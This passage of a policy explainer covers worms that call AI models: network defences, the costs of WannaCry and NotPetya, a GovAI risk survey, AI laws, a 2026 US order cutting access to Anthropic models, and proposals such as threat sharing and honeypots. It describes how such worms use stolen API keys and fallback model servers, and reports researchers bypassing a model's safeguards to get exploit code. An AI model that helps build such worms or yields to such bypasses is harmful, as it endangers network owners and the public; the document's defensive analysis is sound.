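Dividing a network into segments limits how many machines each infected one can reach. Suppose an infected machine can reach 30 others and infects an average of two before someone cleans it. If it could reach only ten, it would infect about 0.7 on average at the same rate, and the outbreak would die out. The real benefit might be smaller because a persistent worm could spend more time on each remaining target. Guan and colleagues also recommend checking the identity and permissions behind every request, including those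 from inside the network.

Segmentation could also give a company its own chokepoint by cutting infected machines off from the worm's model. In the Toronto design, infected cameras and office computers depend on a few captured GPU servers. If the company lets only approved machines connect to those servers, an infected camera can't use a model there. The company would also have to block connections to unknown outside machines, because the worm's copies can fall back on model servers set up earlier, including one that belongs to the attacker.

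An exposed password needs to be changed on every machine that uses it. Several of the Toronto machines shared passwords, and the worm's copies sent each other any they found, so changing a password on only one infected machine would have left the others that used it vulnerable. A different password on each machine would have prevented the worm from using one password to enter several.

The Toronto worm left clear traces in network traffic and on machines, including regular connections on unusual ports, new login keys and the same credentials used on one machine after another. Air and colleagues also list large file transfers, unexpected model software and unusual GPU activity. Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker might try to hide such traces, so defenders shouldn't rely on a fixed list. Heavy use of a normally idle GPU would still be worth investigating.

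Speed matters as much for companies defending their own networks as it does for providers. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, while their agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. The slower Toronto worm had reached half its network after five days. A company that automatically isolates suspicious machines can act within minutes, although it will sometimes disconnect one doing legitimate work.

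Cleaning machines one at a time may fail because surviving copies of the worm can infect them again. It is safer to disconnect an infected machine, remove the worm, fix the flaw and change the passwords before reconnecting it. If many machines are infected, the owner may have to disconnect a whole network segment at once.

Most households can't do any of this, but they can install updates and keep smart devices on a separate network from their computers, which many home routers allow. Internet providers can warn customers whose devices are scanning for others, and manufacturers can stop selling devices with default passwords. Some cheap devices never receive security updates, and the only reliable protection is to disconnect or replace them.

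## How much harm is at stake and which policies would reduce it

Worms that destroy data can cost billions of dollars. The two most damaging since 2009 were WannaCry, which probably cost about $1 billion, and NotPetya, which probably cost about $10 billion. Small changes to their code could have pushed the damage towards $100 billion. Both ran on fixed code, and nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for worms that call a model as they spread. A small survey suggests that keeping the most capable models on providers' servers would reduce the risk from worms that AI helps people write. As of December 2026, the main AI laws require safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers, but most other policies are voluntary or only proposed.

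### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. By the end of June, attackers had used them in two worms. WannaCry, which apparently came from North Korea, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya made whole disks unreadable. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, but it also spread to companies in other countries.

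In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated what the two attacks cost. For NotPetya, they relied mainly on an academic study that added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine. The study found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue among those companies' suppliers and customers by comparing them with similar firms that the worm had not affected. The total may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies and about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine.

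The evidence on WannaCry's cost is weaker. Extrapolating from its cost to English hospitals gives about $1 billion worldwide, while assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection gives about $4 billion.

The WannaCry worm could have done much more damage. Before encrypting a computer's files, it checked whether a certain web address was live, and stopped if it was. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which unintentionally prevented most of the damage. By then the worm had infected about 230,000 computers, and the number was doubling every 1.2 hours. At that rate, it would have reached about 24 million computers in another eight hours.

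Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of either worm would have caused roughly $100 billion in damage in 2017. Simple extrapolation gives trillions, which is implausible because owners would have disconnected their machines, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. The insurer Lloyd's modelled similar attacks and put the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion. Security has improved since 2017, so Halstead and Righetti treat about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today.

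### How GovAI estimates the risk from AI

Halstead and Righetti asked how much this risk would grow if AI made such worms easier to write. They argue that the hardest part of writing one is developing what they call an elite exploit. This is code that takes over a computer remotely, gains at least administrator privileges, needs no action from the user, and works on more than 10 million systems.

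Before 2005, lone hackers often released worms that infected hundreds of thousands of computers or more. Better email filtering and automatic patching made this much harder. The only two major worms in the study's data since 2009 came just after the Shadow Brokers released elite exploits for free. Exploit brokers now offer $1 million to $9 million for an exploit of that kind.

The study's risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies capability (the chance that the attackers could launch such a worm within a year) by willingness (the chance that at least one of them would do so if able). Calling the result *p*, the chance of at least one attack from any class is

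1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Multiplying this chance by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage for the year. Suppose one class has a 10% chance of attacking, another has a 5% chance, and the others have none. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If an attack would cause $20 billion in damage, the expected damage is $2.9 billion.

The formula treats the classes as independent, although a leak like the one in 2017 could help several of them at once. It also covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security.

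Halstead and Righetti estimate that the chance a moderately skilled lone hacker can develop an elite exploit today is about zero. In their AI scenario, a quarter of these hackers could do it with three months of full-time work. The scenario assumes that anyone can download the models and that they have no safeguards.

They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people responded in summer 2025 and 17 the following winter. The table gives the median answers for 2026 from the summer round. The first row is worked back from the increases the study reports.

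| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance in the AI scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage in the AI scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion attack therefore roughly triples in the AI scenario. This increase is more informative than the dollar amounts, which even Halstead and Righetti doubt. They think the estimates of $10 billion and $15 billion without further AI progress are implausibly high, because major worms since 2009 have caused an average of only about $1 billion in damage a year. Their own risk model suggests that the AI scenario would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

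The sample is also very small, with eight experts answering in the first round and four in the second. Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study.

Respondents had to assume that the capability already existed, so these numbers aren't predictions for 2026. Most expected it to arrive around 2030 or a little later. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative. They can't rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet their definition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

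### What carries over to worms that call a model

In the GovAI scenario, AI helps someone write a worm, and the finished worm spreads without AI. A provider could therefore act against such a worm only before its release, by refusing to help write it. The study explicitly excludes worms that act as agents and change their own code after release.

The damage estimates still apply fairly well to worms that call a model, because a wiped computer costs its owner about the same however the worm got in. The evidence on people's willingness to release worms also applies fairly well, since those who would release one kind would probably release the other.

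The estimates of capability don't apply to this kind of worm. The Toronto worm needed no elite exploit, so people who could never write another WannaCry may be able to build one like it. But it took days to spread through a small network, whereas WannaCry infections were doubling in little more than an hour. Unless worms that reason about each target become much faster, defenders will have far more time to stop one before it causes $10 billion in damage.

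Every copy of WannaCry contacted a single outside web address, and someone else could use that dependence to stop the damage. A worm that calls a hosted model would have a similar dependence, but with many stolen keys it would have many ways to reach a model. Even a response within seven hours came too late for the 230,000 computers WannaCry infected.

### Hosted-only access and a head start for defenders

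The survey compared two policies with releasing the models for anyone to download. Under the first, a company keeps its model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests to find software flaws or write exploits, and tries to stop users from getting around the refusals. Under the second, the public first gets this restricted version, while four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers get an unrestricted one. After four months, anyone can download the model without safeguards.

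The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion attack. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

Most thought hosted-only access would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, because sophisticated ones could get past the safeguards or steal the model. Some noted that a provider could spot suspicious patterns in its traffic but would still have trouble telling criminals from security researchers. How much the policy helps therefore depends on who is most likely to release a worm, and the study's estimates of that differ widely. If the main danger is the many lone hackers whom AI would newly enable, safeguards that stop only them would still help a lot.

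Hosted-only access should help more against a worm that calls a model, because the provider could refuse its requests both before and after the worm is released. The survey did not cover this. The benefit would be smaller if the worm could instead use a small model running on its victims' machines.

Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough for defenders, who may have many flaws to fix. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of computers running widely used software get a patch within two weeks to three months of its release. If defenders took two months to find and fix a flaw, and the patch took another three months to reach 90% of machines, a tenth would still be vulnerable after five months. By then, criminals would have had the unrestricted model for a month. Some respondents also argued that the model's eventual release would cancel most of the benefit.

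Anthropic has tried something similar without the open release. It first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, and later offered Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public.

Both policies have drawbacks for legitimate users. Safeguards that stop criminals from finding software flaws also stop companies from finding them in their own products. A vetted programme favours large organisations, so a small hospital or an independent researcher may have to manage with a weaker model. Researchers use downloadable models to study how models work and to repeat one another's experiments, which is much harder when a provider can change or withdraw the model.

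Hosted models can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic made customers who use Fable 5 accept 30-day data retention, and conceded that this hurt its relations with them. The rule helps investigators, but law firms and hospitals that use the model have to leave confidential text with Anthropic for a month.

### What the law requires

Three laws apply most directly to the companies that develop the largest models. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require these companies to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act requires companies to test for and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models.

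All three also require developers to report incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU's rules have applied since August 2025 and require companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

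These duties would rarely help stop a worm early. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of $1 billion in damage, about what WannaCry cost in total. A provider that finds malware using a stolen key on a few dozen machines would probably have nothing to report under that law. A 15-day deadline is also far too slow for an outbreak that doubles every day. The laws don't require a company to warn its competitors, and the reporting rules don't cover someone who leaves a small model server open to the internet.

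Companies set their own thresholds too. Under its safety framework, OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. An attack as costly as NotPetya, at about $10 billion, would exceed California's $1 billion threshold but not OpenAI's.

The table shows the status of the main policies as of December 2026.

| Policy | Law | Voluntary practice | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
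| Incident reports | Serious incidents, for developers of the largest models | Published threat reports, and some early warnings to governments | A common format for alerts |
| Identity checks on customers | No general duty in the three AI laws | Some providers check suspicious customers | Duties for cloud companies, and digital IDs for agents |
| Sharing threat data between providers | No duty in the three AI laws | Informal warnings | A permanent international exchange |
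| Secure defaults for self-run servers | EU rules for commercial software, mostly from December 2027 | Each developer decides | A password whenever the owner makes a server public |
| Honeypots for agents | No duty in the three AI laws | Security companies run some | Public funding and shared research |

### Identity checks on customers

A provider that verifies its customers' identities can ban a person or company, not just an account. This should make it harder for malware authors to pay for their own access and for resellers to register thousands of accounts. It does little about stolen keys, because the rightful owner has already passed the identity check.

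In the United States, the debate about identity checks concerns China more than malware. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group, wants Congress to make cloud companies check their customers so that organisations controlled by the Chinese Communist Party can't rent advanced chips. It supports the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill was still before Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) discussed its possible effects on data centres.

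Rules requiring API providers to identify their customers might not cover a criminal who buys a small amount of model access. Extending them to everyone would require millions of ordinary users to hand over identity documents, and whoever stored those documents would become a target for thieves. It would also exclude people who lack suitable documents and people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. It seems better to ask for identification only when a customer wants unusually dangerous capabilities or behaves suspiciously.

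Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose that an agent connecting to an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power company, would carry a digital credential that identifies it and that the operator could verify and record. They want governments to fund technology that protects privacy and to encourage or require these operators to adopt the system.

Attackers would not register their agents, but if legitimate agents carried credentials, an agent without one would stand out. Registration would work less well against prompt worms, which spread through legitimate agents with valid credentials. The credentials could still help investigators trace which agents had exchanged messages. Without good privacy protection, records of those exchanges would also reveal a great deal about what the agents' owners do.

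### When the US government withdrew access

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could quickly make a provider withdraw a hosted model, but that doing so selectively is hard. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

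Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. LBC reported that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions.

In a letter, a copy of which was seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

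Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including a small model of its own and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If so, cutting off Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because they could have used any of the other models.

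The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

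Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to notify it quickly of serious misuse.

The episode involved no malware, but it shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours, which would be impossible with a model that people had already downloaded. The order cut off a great many people who had done nothing wrong, including some who were using the models to defend networks. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. If a worm depended on one provider, it would make more sense to refuse the worm's requests or cancel its keys, and to switch off the whole model only if that failed.

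The legal basis for the order remains doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many members of Congress think the department needs new powers to regulate remote access.

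Legion LegalTech, a start-up with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, saying that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm that the case ended after access returned, so it did not establish whether the department had the power to issue the order.

Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism of the order from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objected that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public unsure what the threat is. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

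A clear procedure would matter even more in a real outbreak. If officials had already decided what evidence they needed and which accounts could stay open, they could act quickly without cutting off hospitals and network defenders.

### Sharing warnings

Most sharing between providers is still voluntary. As part of the June settlement, Anthropic promised to give US officials its threat reports before publication and to join a government clearinghouse for information about software flaws. These promises concern only one company and one government, so they don't ensure that a provider in another country will hear about a worm in time to refuse its requests.

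Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The technique that led to the Commerce order would presumably score low on the first, because weaker models could do what it made possible. If companies and officials had already agreed on such a scale, they might have settled their disagreement without a shutdown.

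Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose going further with an international exchange modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, an existing organisation for sharing threat information. They ask governments and AI companies to begin planning it.

Sharing more data would also make mistakes more harmful. If one provider mistook a security tester for an attacker, several companies might ban that person. Members of an exchange could reduce this risk by sharing a description of the malware instead of customers' conversations, giving each warning an expiry date, and letting people appeal.

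### Secure defaults and honeypots

The simplest policy for exposed model servers is for programs such as Ollama to require a password on them. Setting one up would take legitimate users a few minutes and reveal nothing about them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software sold in the EU to have secure default settings, mostly from December 2027. The Act has lighter rules for some open-source projects and exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so its effect on model servers will depend on who distributes the server software and how. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer smart devices since April 2024, which should make newer devices somewhat harder for worms to enter.

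Security companies already run honeypots that imitate model servers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want more decoys that look like targets, to attract agents trying to break in. These decoys can catch an agent that runs its own model and never contacts a provider. The researchers recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents, and that governments and charitable funders pay for public research into better designs.

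Operators can set up honeypots without new laws, and honeypots place very little burden on legitimate users. But they can compromise privacy, as when a decoy model server received an unsuspecting programmer's files. Operators should delete such material and share only what they need to identify an attacker. They may also need to keep some details of their decoys secret, because an attacker who learns to recognise one can avoid the rest.
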